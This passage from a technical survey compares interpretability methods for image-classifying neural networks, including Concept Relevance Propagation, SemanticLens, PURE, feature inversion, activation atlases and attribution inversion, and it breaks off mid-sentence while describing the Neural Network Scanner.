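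To check these maps, Gu and colleagues covered the 9 by 9 pixels around each map's brightest point with average values from the dataset and measured how all eight activations changed. If a map is right, covering its patch should affect its own neuron more than the others, and it often did. The two tiger maps led to the same patch, so their tests gave the same result. The published results cover one photograph and include no overall success rate, although Gu and colleagues say that other neurons and patch sizes behaved similarly. They also found that many active neurons share the same map even after the subtraction.

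The check is informative because it compares several neurons. In a simpler test, Gu and colleagues covered one patch in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured only how much the correct class's score dropped. For AlexNet, the contrastive maps produced the largest average drops (0.209 and 0.203, against 0.184 for guided backpropagation and 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation). For VGG16, guided backpropagation produced the largest (0.448, against 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive maps and 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation). But guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every class, so here too a large drop does not show that the covered pixels favour one class over another.

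### Concept Relevance Propagation

A contrastive map shows which pixels contributed to a neuron's activation, but not what the neuron responded to there. If the map highlights a tiger's face, the neuron might respond to stripes, to fur or to the colour orange. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adds example images to show which. It usually treats a whole channel as the unit of analysis, on the assumption that a filter detects the same feature at every position.

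One starts from a class score and propagates relevance down to the chosen layer. There one keeps the relevance of a single channel $c$, sets that of all the other channels to zero, and continues to the pixels. For a neuron at position $(p,q)$ in channel $k$, the rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,k)} = \delta_{kc}\,\frac{a_i\, w_{i,(p,q,k)}}{\sum_h a_h\, w_{h,(p,q,k)}}\;R_{(p,q,k)}$$

where $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if $k$ is the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Apart from this factor, it is ordinary relevance propagation.

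Each neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions however much it receives, so the maps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. If the rule conserves relevance, the values in each channel's map also add up to that channel's contribution to the class score. The earlier networks P and Q had identical heatmaps, but their two channel maps would total 3 and 1 in P and 1 and 3 in Q.

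To show what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the images in which the channel had the most relevance for a class. They crop and mask each image so that only the part highlighted by the channel's own map remains visible. It is more common to pick the images that activate the channel most strongly, but a strong activation may not affect the output. In one VGG16 network, the images with the highest activation suggested that a group of channels responded to white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels mostly to detect written characters. Relevance also depends on the class, so a channel can have different examples for each class.

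A photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, shows what channel maps add to an ordinary heatmap. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Achtibat and colleagues note that heatmaps of birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. The channel maps and their examples showed that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the torso. The channel for red spots responded to both the head and a red stripe in the tail. Achtibat and colleagues named these features by interpreting the examples, and another reader might describe them differently.

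Another of their experiments shows that adding up the channels can hide differences between classes. In a VGG16 network, four channels responded to buttons and keys and had partly similar activations on the same photographs. When the network identified a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Adding these channels into one heatmap cancels some of the positive and negative scores that separate the two classes. A picture of the activations alone would also miss the difference.

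Channel maps can also suggest where to intervene. A heatmap for the class "safe" highlighted a horizontal band where the photograph had a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found the 20 channels with the most relevance in that band and set them to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it still classified the photograph correctly. They then searched the dataset for other uses of one of the channels and found that it helped the network to recognise whistles, mops, screws and can openers from similar watermarks, but also pumas from their whiskers and spiders' webs from their threads. Removing the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore make it worse at recognising pumas and webs.

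In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people without specialist knowledge. They trained two versions of VGG16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of images with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected the network's prediction. The researchers tested five explanation methods, each with a separate group of 25 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

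| Explanation | Correct when the border had an effect | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. Participants who saw Concept Relevance Propagation were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other method, but they gave their explanations the lowest clarity rating of the five groups. The other methods also included ordinary relevance propagation and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, although they did little better than chance.

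The study supports the claim that people can learn more from separate channel maps with examples than from a single heatmap. It does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples, since one group saw both and the others saw neither. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, and finding an unknown one among hundreds of channels would be harder.

### Searching a network with SemanticLens

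Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, try to automate that search. Their system assigns a vector to every channel of a network, so a user can search for a concept by typing a phrase. Dreyer and colleagues call these units neurons, but in a convolutional layer each is a whole channel.

For each channel $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, usually 30 of them. It crops each image with Concept Relevance Propagation, leaving out areas where the attribution is less than 1 per cent of its maximum. A second network, CLIP, then turns each crop into a vector. CLIP can also turn a phrase into a vector, and it gives similar vectors to pictures and phrases with similar meanings. The average over the set of crops $\mathcal{E}_k$ represents the channel:

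$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \text{CLIP}(x)$$

To search for a phrase with vector $t$, the system ranks the channels by

$$\cos(t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $t_0$ is the vector of an empty phrase. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that has nothing to do with the content of the phrase. Concept Relevance Propagation then measures how much each channel contributed to a particular prediction.

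Dreyer and colleagues searched the channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A search for "person" found one channel for hijabs and another for people with dark skin, and the network used the second to recognise steel drums. More than a hundred channels related to dogs. A search can also reveal concepts that no channel matches, such as the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford in this network.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the channels for the class "ox" with a list of valid features, such as curved horns, and a list of features that should not count. The network relied partly on channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many of the training photographs show farmers at work with their animals. To test this, the researchers generated images that contained these features but no ox. Images with only one of the features were easy to tell from real photographs of oxen by their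 "ox" score. The area under the curve, which is 1 when every real photograph scores higher than every generated image, was above 0.98. With all three features it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. The researchers also examined 26 other classes, and in each one at least one relevant channel did not match a valid feature. For example, the network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

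They also examined a VGG16 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. Some channels responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin, which should not affect the diagnosis. Removing 40 of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts, and adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Only retraining the network on images with artificial artefacts made it much less sensitive.

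The melanoma result shows the risk of explaining a network one channel at a time. SemanticLens found channels that clearly responded to red skin, but removing them did not remove most of the network's response to it. Other channels probably carried the same information in a form that the labels did not capture. SemanticLens also picks its examples by activation, although Achtibat and colleagues had shown that this can misrepresent how a network uses a channel. Two channels with similar vectors may also serve different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra and boarfish stripes, which CLIP represents with similar vectors but which may help a classifier to tell the two animals apart.

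### Too many maps to inspect

The most obvious objection to separate maps is that there are too many. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) reports that Concept Relevance Propagation produces about 8,000 maps for one photograph in ResNet-34, even with only one map per channel. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, a limit often put at seven.

Looking only at the channels with the most relevance does not solve the problem. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that the top ten maps for a photograph tend to highlight the same feature. They therefore take about 300 of the most relevant maps and condense them into ten with non-negative matrix factorisation. If each map is one row of a matrix $M$, the method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

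$$M \approx WH$$

The ten rows of $H$ are the new maps, and $W$ contains the amount of each one needed to approximate each original map. Since the method can add maps but not subtract them, the new maps tend to correspond to separate parts of the image.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the result on 300 photographs of five easily confused bird species. Following an ornithological guide, they outlined two to four features of each species, such as the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. They scored each set of maps on each feature by finding the map that overlapped most with the outline and dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. On average, the 300 original maps scored highest and the ten condensed maps came second, while the ten most relevant original maps did much worse on every feature. Because only the best match counted, larger sets had an advantage, which makes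 the condensed maps' score more impressive.

The condensed maps did not always match the experts' features. For the white-crowned sparrow, one map combined the orange beak with the black stripes on the head. For the Bohemian waxwing, two maps split a pair of white wing stripes that the experts treated as one feature. The network may have learned features that differ from the experts', so low overlap does not prove a map is wrong.

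Replying this way means accepting part of the objection, because the ten maps explain combinations rather than single neurons or channels. Kondapaneni and colleagues can still trace each map back to the channels with the most similar maps. SemanticLens keeps the original channels and lets the user search them. This works well for concepts the user thinks of, but someone still has to inspect the channels that match none of them.

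Another way to reduce the information is to leave out neurons that played no part in the decision. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow*, claim that the usual maps for intermediate layers include many such neurons, which they call abandoned neurons. For example, neurons that a pooling layer does not select have no influence through that layer. The paper's method, NAFlow, starts from the output of the last convolutional layer and inverts the layers one at a time to recover only the values that took part in the decision. It then weights these values with gradient-based coefficients and adds up the channels.

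Liao and colleagues' claim that no existing method excludes abandoned neurons is too broad. It holds for Grad-CAM, which gives every neuron its channel's average gradient and can therefore assign a nonzero score to a neuron whose own gradient is zero. But gradient times activation gives a score of zero to any neuron in which a small change cannot affect the output, because that neuron's gradient is zero.

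Liao and colleagues' evidence for NAFlow consists of example maps from nine networks. In a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM's maps for the earlier layers were scattered, while NAFlow's gradually spread over the whole object. A neater map is not necessarily more accurate, and they did not test theirs by covering pixels. NAFlow also produces one map per layer, so different scores can still cancel out or add up to the same total.

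### Neurons with several meanings

Even a manageable number of heatmaps is hard to interpret if the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to unrelated things. The example images for one neuron might show both dogs and mazes, and a heatmap of a new photograph would not show which of the two the neuron was responding to. Because of such neurons, some researchers conclude that combinations of channels are a better unit of analysis.

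SemanticLens can at least help find these neurons. It sorts the CLIP vectors of a neuron's examples into two groups and measures how much the groups' averages differ. Dreyer and colleagues compared this measure, and two others for the clarity and similarity of the examples, with the judgements of more than 218 Mechanical Turk participants. They found correlations above 0.74. Networks with few channels per layer, such as ResNet-18, tended to have more polysemantic neurons, possibly because the same channel has to serve several purposes.

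*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) goes further and splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons. It assumes that each meaning depends on a different group of neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, it uses gradient times activation to compute how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to that activation. Images in which the neuron has the same meaning should have similar lists of contributions, so a standard clustering method sorts the lists into groups, and each group becomes one virtual neuron. For a new photograph, *PURE* computes the contributions again and picks the nearest group. It separated one neuron's examples of lipstick from its examples of boars.

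The contributions from the layer below reflect only what activated the neuron. Clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer would be simpler, but those activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things unrelated to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its examples had quite different activations depending on whether they also contained aeroplanes or boats.

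In tests on three ResNets, the groups from PURE were more uniform and further apart than groups based on activations. The researchers measured similarity with CLIP and left tests with people to future work. In the main experiments they also fixed the number of groups at two, so the method would split a neuron with one meaning and could leave a neuron with three meanings only partly separated. Results with three, four and five groups followed the same trend, but the user still has to decide how many meanings a neuron has before seeing a map for each.

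## The case for one picture of the layer, made by optimising an image

Separate maps show what each neuron or channel responds to, but not how the neurons work together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, argue that a network rarely uses its neurons in isolation, and that neurons may be hard for people to understand in isolation. They compare neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, which can spell every English word but show far less than words do about what English can express. On this view, a picture should show a combination of neurons.

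A layer with hundreds of channels has far too many combinations of channels to draw them all, so one has to choose. The obvious choice is the combination that was active when the network processed a particular photograph. To explain the network's answer, one may prefer the combination that mattered most to that answer. Either way, software stores the combination as a set of numbers, called the target, and optimises an image until the layer's activations resemble it. The resulting image has shapes, colours and textures, so it can show fur or a collar where a heatmap shows only a bright square.

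One can also visualise a layer without a target, by finding an image that makes the sum of the layer's squared activations as large as possible. *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising this sum, called the DeepDream objective, for understanding a layer as a whole. The resulting image shows what activates the layer strongly in general, but not how the network processed any particular photograph.

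### Matching a layer's activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph one can reconstruct from a layer's activations alone. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the activation tensor for an image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ the tensor that the original photograph produced. Their method looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

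The first term is the mismatch between the two tensors. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that activates nothing. The second term, the image prior, penalises images that do not look natural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The prior is necessary because many images produce almost the same activations, including images that look like nothing in particular. Earlier researchers had shown that carefully designed noise could make any two images nearly indistinguishable under SIFT, an older, hand-designed image descriptor. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such noise hardly ever occurs in photographs, so the search should avoid it.

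Their prior has two parts. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them within a normal range. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

Suppose the brightness along a row rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a single jump adds 1 to the penalty, and so do four steps of 0.25. With $\beta = 2$, the jump still adds 1 but the four steps together add only 0.25, so the optimisation favours gradual changes and softer edges.

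Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG, another hand-designed descriptor. The average error of the reconstructions, measured in the descriptor, was 28.1 per cent, against 66.2 per cent for an existing inversion method. They then turned to a network similar to AlexNet and found that several of its layers keep photographically accurate information about the image, though later layers discard more and more. From the 1,000 numbers that the network computes just before its final probabilities, they produced five different reconstructions of one photograph, all of which give practically the same numbers when fed back into the network. Each reconstruction is therefore only one of a set of possible images, and the differences within the set show what the layer discards.

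*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a second network to turn activations back into images. This network learns its own image prior from the training photographs, and after training, each reconstruction takes little compute. But because it learns from the activations of real photographs, it might do badly on an edited target. Optimisation can work with any target, as long as the network being visualised has gradients.

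### Aligning with a target

Matching a layer's activations exactly is the right goal for finding out what information the layer keeps. It is less suitable for explaining a decision, because neurons with no effect on the class score also count towards the match. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) keeps the general form of the objective but lets the measure of mismatch vary. Depending on the measure, the same method performs inversion, activation maximisation (the basis of feature visualisation) or caricature.

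For a target $T$, one can write the squared distance as

$$\|\Phi(x)-T\|^2 = \|\Phi(x)\|^2 - 2\,\Phi(x)\cdot T + \|T\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so minimising the distance means making the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot T$ large while keeping the activations small overall. If we maximise only the dot product, nothing limits the size of the activations. The image can then activate the target's neurons much more strongly than the photograph did, which exaggerates the features in the target.

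The dot product also allows targets that no image could match exactly. Attribution scores can be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU, and they have a different scale because they measure contributions to an output. An image's activations can still point in roughly the same direction as the scores.

However, an image can get a large dot product just by activating many neurons strongly, whether or not they belong to the target. Cosine similarity has the opposite fault. It depends only on direction, so an image that barely activates the layer can get a perfect score. Carter and colleagues combine the two. For activations $h$ and a target $v$, they maximise

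$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n}$$

which is the dot product multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine similarity. The table below compares the objectives, with $n = 1$, for a target of (1, 0) in a layer with two neurons.

| Activations of the image | Squared distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Dot product times cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A: (3, 3) | 13 | 3 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
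| Image B: (2.5, 0) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Image C: (0.1, 0) | 0.81 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Image C is closest to the target, although it hardly activates the layer. Image A has the largest dot product, but half of its activation is in a neuron outside the target. Image B scores highest on the combined objective because it activates the target neuron strongly and the other not at all. The same target can lead to different pictures, depending on the objective.

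### The optimisation step by step

The software first runs the photograph through the network up to the chosen layer and stores the activations. If the target consists of attribution scores, it also runs a backward pass to compute them. It then changes only the pixels of the new image, keeping the target and the network's weights fixed.

The new image usually starts as random noise, so any resemblance to the photograph must come from the target or the image prior. At each step, the software runs the image through the network up to the layer and calculates the objective. It then computes the objective's gradient for every pixel by backpropagation and adjusts all the pixels slightly. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the update

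$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu - \eta\,\nabla E(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mu$$

where $E$ is the quantity to minimise and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps. The adjustment $\mu$ combines the latest gradient with earlier ones, so a single unusual gradient has less influence.

The optimisation runs for a few hundred steps, reduces the learning rate to a tenth, and repeats this until the image settles. The result may not be the best possible image, because the objective can have many local optima. A mismatch cannot fall below zero, but a dot product may keep rising as the image becomes more extreme, so a user who maximises one has to limit the pixel values or the number of steps.

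Without an image prior, the optimised image is mostly high-frequency noise. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions, which both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To reduce the noise, one can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. These random changes favour larger shapes over patterns that only work at one exact position.

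Another technique is to describe the image as a sum of waves and optimise the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. This changes the route the optimisation takes, and often which local optimum it reaches, without changing which images score best. A prior learned from photographs gives the most realistic pictures, though it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the prior or from the network.

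### Activation grids

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies inversion to every position of a layer separately. At position $(i,j)$, the target is the list of all the channels' activations there:

$$v_{ij} = (A^1_{ij}, A^2_{ij}, \ldots, A^K_{ij})$$

A middle layer of GoogLeNet has 528 channels and a 14 by 14 grid of positions, which gives 196 targets of 528 numbers each. The optimisation turns each target into a small picture, called an icon, and the icons together form an activation grid. For a photograph of a dog, one icon might show a floppy ear and another might show fur. Icons from earlier layers show mostly edges, while those from later layers show more complicated shapes and parts of objects.

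The grid has the same layout as a Grad-CAM heatmap, but each square summarises 528 activations as a picture instead of a single number. The optimisation makes every picture vivid, even where the photograph barely activated the layer, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes each picture's area proportional to the length of its activation vector.

Size shows how strong the activations were, not whether they affected the output. The article shows their effect with a coloured overlay. It computes each position's contribution to each of the 1,000 classes as gradient times activation, then compresses the results into a few colours. When the user points at a square, a legend lists the classes that the position supports most. The icon shows everything that was active at the position, but the overlay gives only the total effect, without dividing it among the features in the icon. The article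 acknowledges that several concepts often share a position and are hard to separate in this display.

More recent research also treats all the channels at one position as a unit. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) points out that scores for single neurons do not determine how important the whole vector is. If two neurons at a position have scores of 3 and −1, adding the scores gives 2 and adding their absolute values gives 4, and these two rules can rank positions differently. The paper avoids this choice by assigning relevance directly to the vector. It treats scores for single neurons as answering a different question, not as a mistake.

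### Keeping only the channels that matter

An activation grid for a photograph of a dog on a lawn may show a lot of grass, even if the grass had no effect on the label. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove such features from the target before inverting it. They look for a small set of channels that is enough to produce the original class score.

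They give each channel a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and multiply all of the channel's activations by it. For a chosen number of channels $a$, they look for the mask

$$m_a = \arg\max_m\; F_{+}\big(m \otimes \Phi(x)\big) - \lambda R_a(m)$$

where $F_+$ is the part of the network above the layer, which turns the masked activations into a class score. The penalty $R_a$ pushes exactly $a$ of the mask values to 1 and the others to 0. To compute it, one sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by $a$ ones. With four channels and $a = 1$, for example, a mask of (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) when sorted. Its squared distance from (0, 0, 0, 1) is 0.06, so the mask is already close to selecting a single channel.

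Fong and colleagues applied this to the GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels. They tried 21 values of $a$, from 1 to 528, and kept the smallest one for which the masked activations gave at least the original class score. In one example $a$ was 25, so switching off the other 503 channels did not lower the score.

They then made two pictures of each photograph. The first is an image $I$ that maximises the dot product with the full activations, $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(I)$. The second uses the masked activations:

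$$I^* = \arg\max_I\; \big(m \otimes \Phi(x)\big)\cdot\Phi(I)$$

The first picture shows what the layer encoded about the photograph, and the second emphasises what the selected channels encoded. Features that are clear in both probably mattered to the class score, while features that fade in the second probably did not. Fong and colleagues say the comparison gives a clear idea of the photograph's most discriminative features, but they judged this by eye and did not measure how well the pictures agree with the network's behaviour.

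They also averaged the masks of all the ImageNet validation images in each class to identify the channel that the class relies on most. Feature inversions of these channels looked highly specific to the class, though this was again judged by eye.

The masks have one clear advantage over gradient-based scores. Fong and colleagues ran the rest of the network on the masked activations, so they know that the selected channels are enough. But this does not show that the selected channels are the only ones that matter, since a different set might also be enough. The dot product ignores the channels that the mask has set to zero, so the new image can activate them and may contain features that the mask was meant to remove. A cosine factor would discourage this, because activity outside the target increases $\|h\|$ and lowers the score.

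The masks are also a poor measure of how much each channel contributed. Almost every mask value is close to 0 or 1, so the selected channels appear in proportion to their activations, not their effect on the class score. Channels that lower the score tend to disappear, because removing them raises it.

### Using attribution scores as the target

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses the attribution scores as the target. In the earlier example, both channels had an activation of 1 at the top left in networks P and Q, so a target based on activations would be the same for both networks. With attribution scores, the target is (3, 1) in P and (1, 3) in Q. If the optimisation works as intended, the picture for P should show more fur and the picture for Q more of the collar.

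Hamblin and colleagues wanted to explain what stops a neuron from responding. A neuron that detects bananas should not respond to a duck's bill, although the two may look similar. The network can prevent this response with negative weights, which let some neurons in an earlier layer inhibit the banana neuron while others excite it. To measure both effects, Hamblin and colleagues computed a list of scores $S$, one for each neuron in the earlier layer. Each score is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the later neuron's pre-ReLU value with respect to that activation.

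This only makes sense if the scores roughly add up to the output, which gradient times activation does not guarantee. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 randomly chosen class scores in several networks, using all the ImageNet validation images. In most hidden layers, the sum of the scores correlated almost perfectly with the class score. The correlation was much lower for the pixels, for some very early layers, and in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations. A high correlation was enough for their purpose of finding images with large scores of both signs, though it does not mean that the sum equals the class score.

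They then split the scores into a positive and a negative part:

$$S^+ = \text{ReLU}(S), \qquad S^- = \text{ReLU}(-S)$$

Each part becomes the target for its own picture, one showing what excited the neuron and the other what inhibited it. Scores of 5 and −5 cancel in an ordinary heatmap, but here they produce two separate targets, (5, 0) and (0, 5).

A heatmap can also show excitation and inhibition separately. Hamblin and colleagues add up the positive and negative scores separately at each position, then colour positions red for excitation, blue for inhibition and green for both. They tried this on a GoogLeNet neuron that earlier researchers had described as a curve detector. In some photographs, a curve with the right orientation excited the neuron while a curve elsewhere inhibited it, and the heatmap was easy to read. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from different channels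 at the same position. The heatmap then marked one region as the explanation for both, without showing what in that region caused which effect, whereas two separate pictures can show this.

To make the pictures, they maximise the dot product times a power of the cosine similarity, with $S^+$ or $S^-$ as the target. The result is an attribution inversion if they start from noise, and an accentuation if they start from the original photograph. An accentuation exaggerates the exciting or inhibiting features where they already are. At each step they crop the image at random to between 90 and 99 per cent of its size and add noise. They also record how strongly the gradient acted on each pixel during the optimisation and use this to set the pixel's opacity, so that unimportant areas become transparent.

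They applied this to what they call maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. For three GoogLeNet neurons, they chose photographs whose very large positive and negative scores nearly cancelled, leaving the neuron's value just below zero. The ReLU turns that value into exactly 0, so a picture based on the neuron's own output would show nothing, even though the layer before it had strongly excited and inhibited the neuron.

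Images that give the neuron the most negative value possible are hard to interpret, because the ReLU discards how negative the value was and it is unclear why the network would have learned to produce such values. People also find these images hard to relate to the neuron. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly activated a feature and asked them to pick, from nine other images, the one that activated it most and the one that activated it least. Participants found the most activating image fairly easily in all three layers tested. They were significantly better at finding the least activating image in the first convolutional layer, where it often looked like the same pattern with the colours reversed, than in a middle or late layer.

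The attribution inversions passed a basic test. For 20 random neurons in each of five layers, Hamblin and colleagues made both pictures for ten tense images and ran the pictures back through the network. The pictures for $S^+$ raised the neuron's value, and the pictures for $S^-$ lowered it. This result was not guaranteed, because the optimisation uses only the earlier layer and not the neuron itself. The test does not show that a person would correctly identify which feature in the picture causes the effect.

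A more serious problem is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Features then share neurons, so a feature irrelevant to a later neuron may excite it by accident, and the network learns negative weights to cancel the effect. A photograph with that feature gets large positive and negative scores, although it contains nothing the later neuron is supposed to detect.

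Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, which is enough to compute the answer exactly, each input contributed only to its own output. With fewer neurons, each input also made positive and negative contributions to the other outputs, and these largely cancelled.

GoogLeNet shows signs of this too. In deeper layers, the photographs with the largest scores for one neuron often had the largest scores for many others. Some of them, including dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles, were in the top hundred for at least 15 of the 20 neurons tested. In such a layer, a pair of pictures with strong excitation and inhibition may mainly show how the network cancels interference. Hamblin and colleagues know of no clean way to tell the two cases apart in a full-sized network and suggest separating the shared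 features first.

Their pictures explain the value of one hidden neuron rather than the network's final answer. The method would also work for a class score, since they found that the scores in most hidden layers closely track the class score.

### From one image to an atlas

All the pictures so far depend on a single photograph. Carter and colleagues extended the method to a million photographs by sorting the activations and drawing averages of them. They called the result an activation atlas and made one for GoogLeNet.

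Carter and colleagues run a million photographs through the network and, for each one, record the activations of all the channels at one randomly chosen position. Each recording is a vector of several hundred numbers. A dimensionality reduction method such as UMAP then places the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together. They lay a grid over the map, average the vectors in each cell, and optimise one icon for each average. An icon can be larger if its cell contains more vectors. They also compute gradient times activation for every class and label each cell with the class that its vectors support most on average.

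In a middle layer, one corner of the atlas contains eyes, fur and noses, mostly of no particular species. Icons further down show animal legs, then bare ground, then beaches and water. The water icons support "starfish" and "sea lion" although no animal is visible in them. Other regions show text, fruit arranged by colour, and people. The icons of people support labels for things people use, such as "hammer" and "flute". The skin colour in these icons is uniform, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training data.

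Comparing layers shows how features combine. In the middle layer, sand and water are separate icons that both support "sandbar", while in the last layer a single icon contains both. For "fireboat", an earlier layer has separate clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the water to distinguish them.

Carter and colleagues also made atlases for single classes, using only the activations that support the class. They compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and noticed an icon that seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. This suggested that a baseball might make the network mistake a whale for a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".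 Similarly, an icon that supported "steam locomotive" appeared among those for "scuba diver", probably because the network uses the same features to recognise air tanks.

They tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two in five cases, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. This is stronger evidence than an icon's appearance, because the atlas led to a prediction that could have failed. However, the patches came from comparisons that seemed promising, and Carter and colleagues stress that not every comparison reveals such a patch. They also tested only one network, and adversarial patches, which software optimises to fool a network, work much more reliably.

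The averaging can also hide information. If half the vectors in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the icon shows (0.5, 0.5), a combination that may not occur in any photograph. Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice of grid size can hide important features in this way, and that the layout depends on the dimensionality reduction settings. Similar features also appear at unrelated places in the atlases of different layers or networks, so comparing the atlases of even two slightly different networks reveals little.

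Hamblin and colleagues adapted the activation atlas to attribution scores for a single neuron. Their feature attribution atlas arranges photographs by why they excite or inhibit that neuron. They computed the scores for 100,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the 10,000 with the largest scores overall, which excludes images that don't affect the neuron. The next steps are the same as in an activation atlas.

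| | Activation atlas | Feature attribution atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A whole layer | One neuron, explained through an earlier layer |
| Data | Activations from a million photographs | Attribution scores from 10,000 selected photographs |
| Icons close together | Similar activations | Similar reasons for exciting or inhibiting the neuron |
| Target of each icon | Average activations | Absolute values of the average scores |
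| Additional information | The class that the cell supports most | The neuron's response to the icon, as a border colour |

An activation atlas is better suited to a broad search, since it covers everything that the sampled photographs activate in a layer. Carter and colleagues found the baseball without having a particular neuron in mind. A feature attribution atlas is better suited to a narrower question. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a neuron in GoogLeNet. An image optimised to make the neuron's value as negative as possible suggests that coarse patterns without fine detail inhibit it. That image does not explain what the inhibition is for, because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero. The regions of the atlas where excitation and inhibition meet suggest that the inhibition limits the neuron's response to images that contain both coarse patterns and the pattern that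 excites it.

Taking absolute values lets exciting and inhibiting features appear in the same icon, but the icon doesn't show which is which. Its border colour shows only the neuron's overall response. Hamblin and colleagues also average the scores before taking absolute values. If an earlier neuron has a score of 2 for one photograph and −2 for another in the same cell, its average is 0 and it has no influence on the icon. The map makes this less likely by placing photographs with similar scores together. For a single photograph, the separate pictures for $S^+$ and $S^-$ avoid both problems.

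## The case for one picture of the layer, added up from its neurons

One can picture a whole layer without optimisation by computing a separate image for every neuron directly from the photograph and adding these images up. The result doesn't depend on a random starting image or an image prior, so the same network and photograph always give the same picture. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives a reason for combining neurons: inspecting them one by one offers useful qualitative insights, but little quantitative insight into how the whole network works.

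It is hard to decide how much weight to give each neuron's image. If each image is weighted in proportion to its neuron's effect on the output, the sum is an ordinary pixel heatmap.

### The Neural Network Scanner

In *Understanding neural network through neuron level visualization*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2023) present the Neural Network Scanner, which they compare to a brain scan. It produces a "learning image" for every neuron, the same size as the input, meant to show what the neuron has taken from that input.

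The scanner first splits the photograph into as many images as it has pixels. Each contains one pixel in its original place and zeros everywhere else. A neuron in the first hidden layer then receives the weighted sum of these one-pixel images, with the same weights that the network applies to the pixels. If the neuron is inactive, its learning image is blank. Each later layer combines the learning images of the layer below in the same way:

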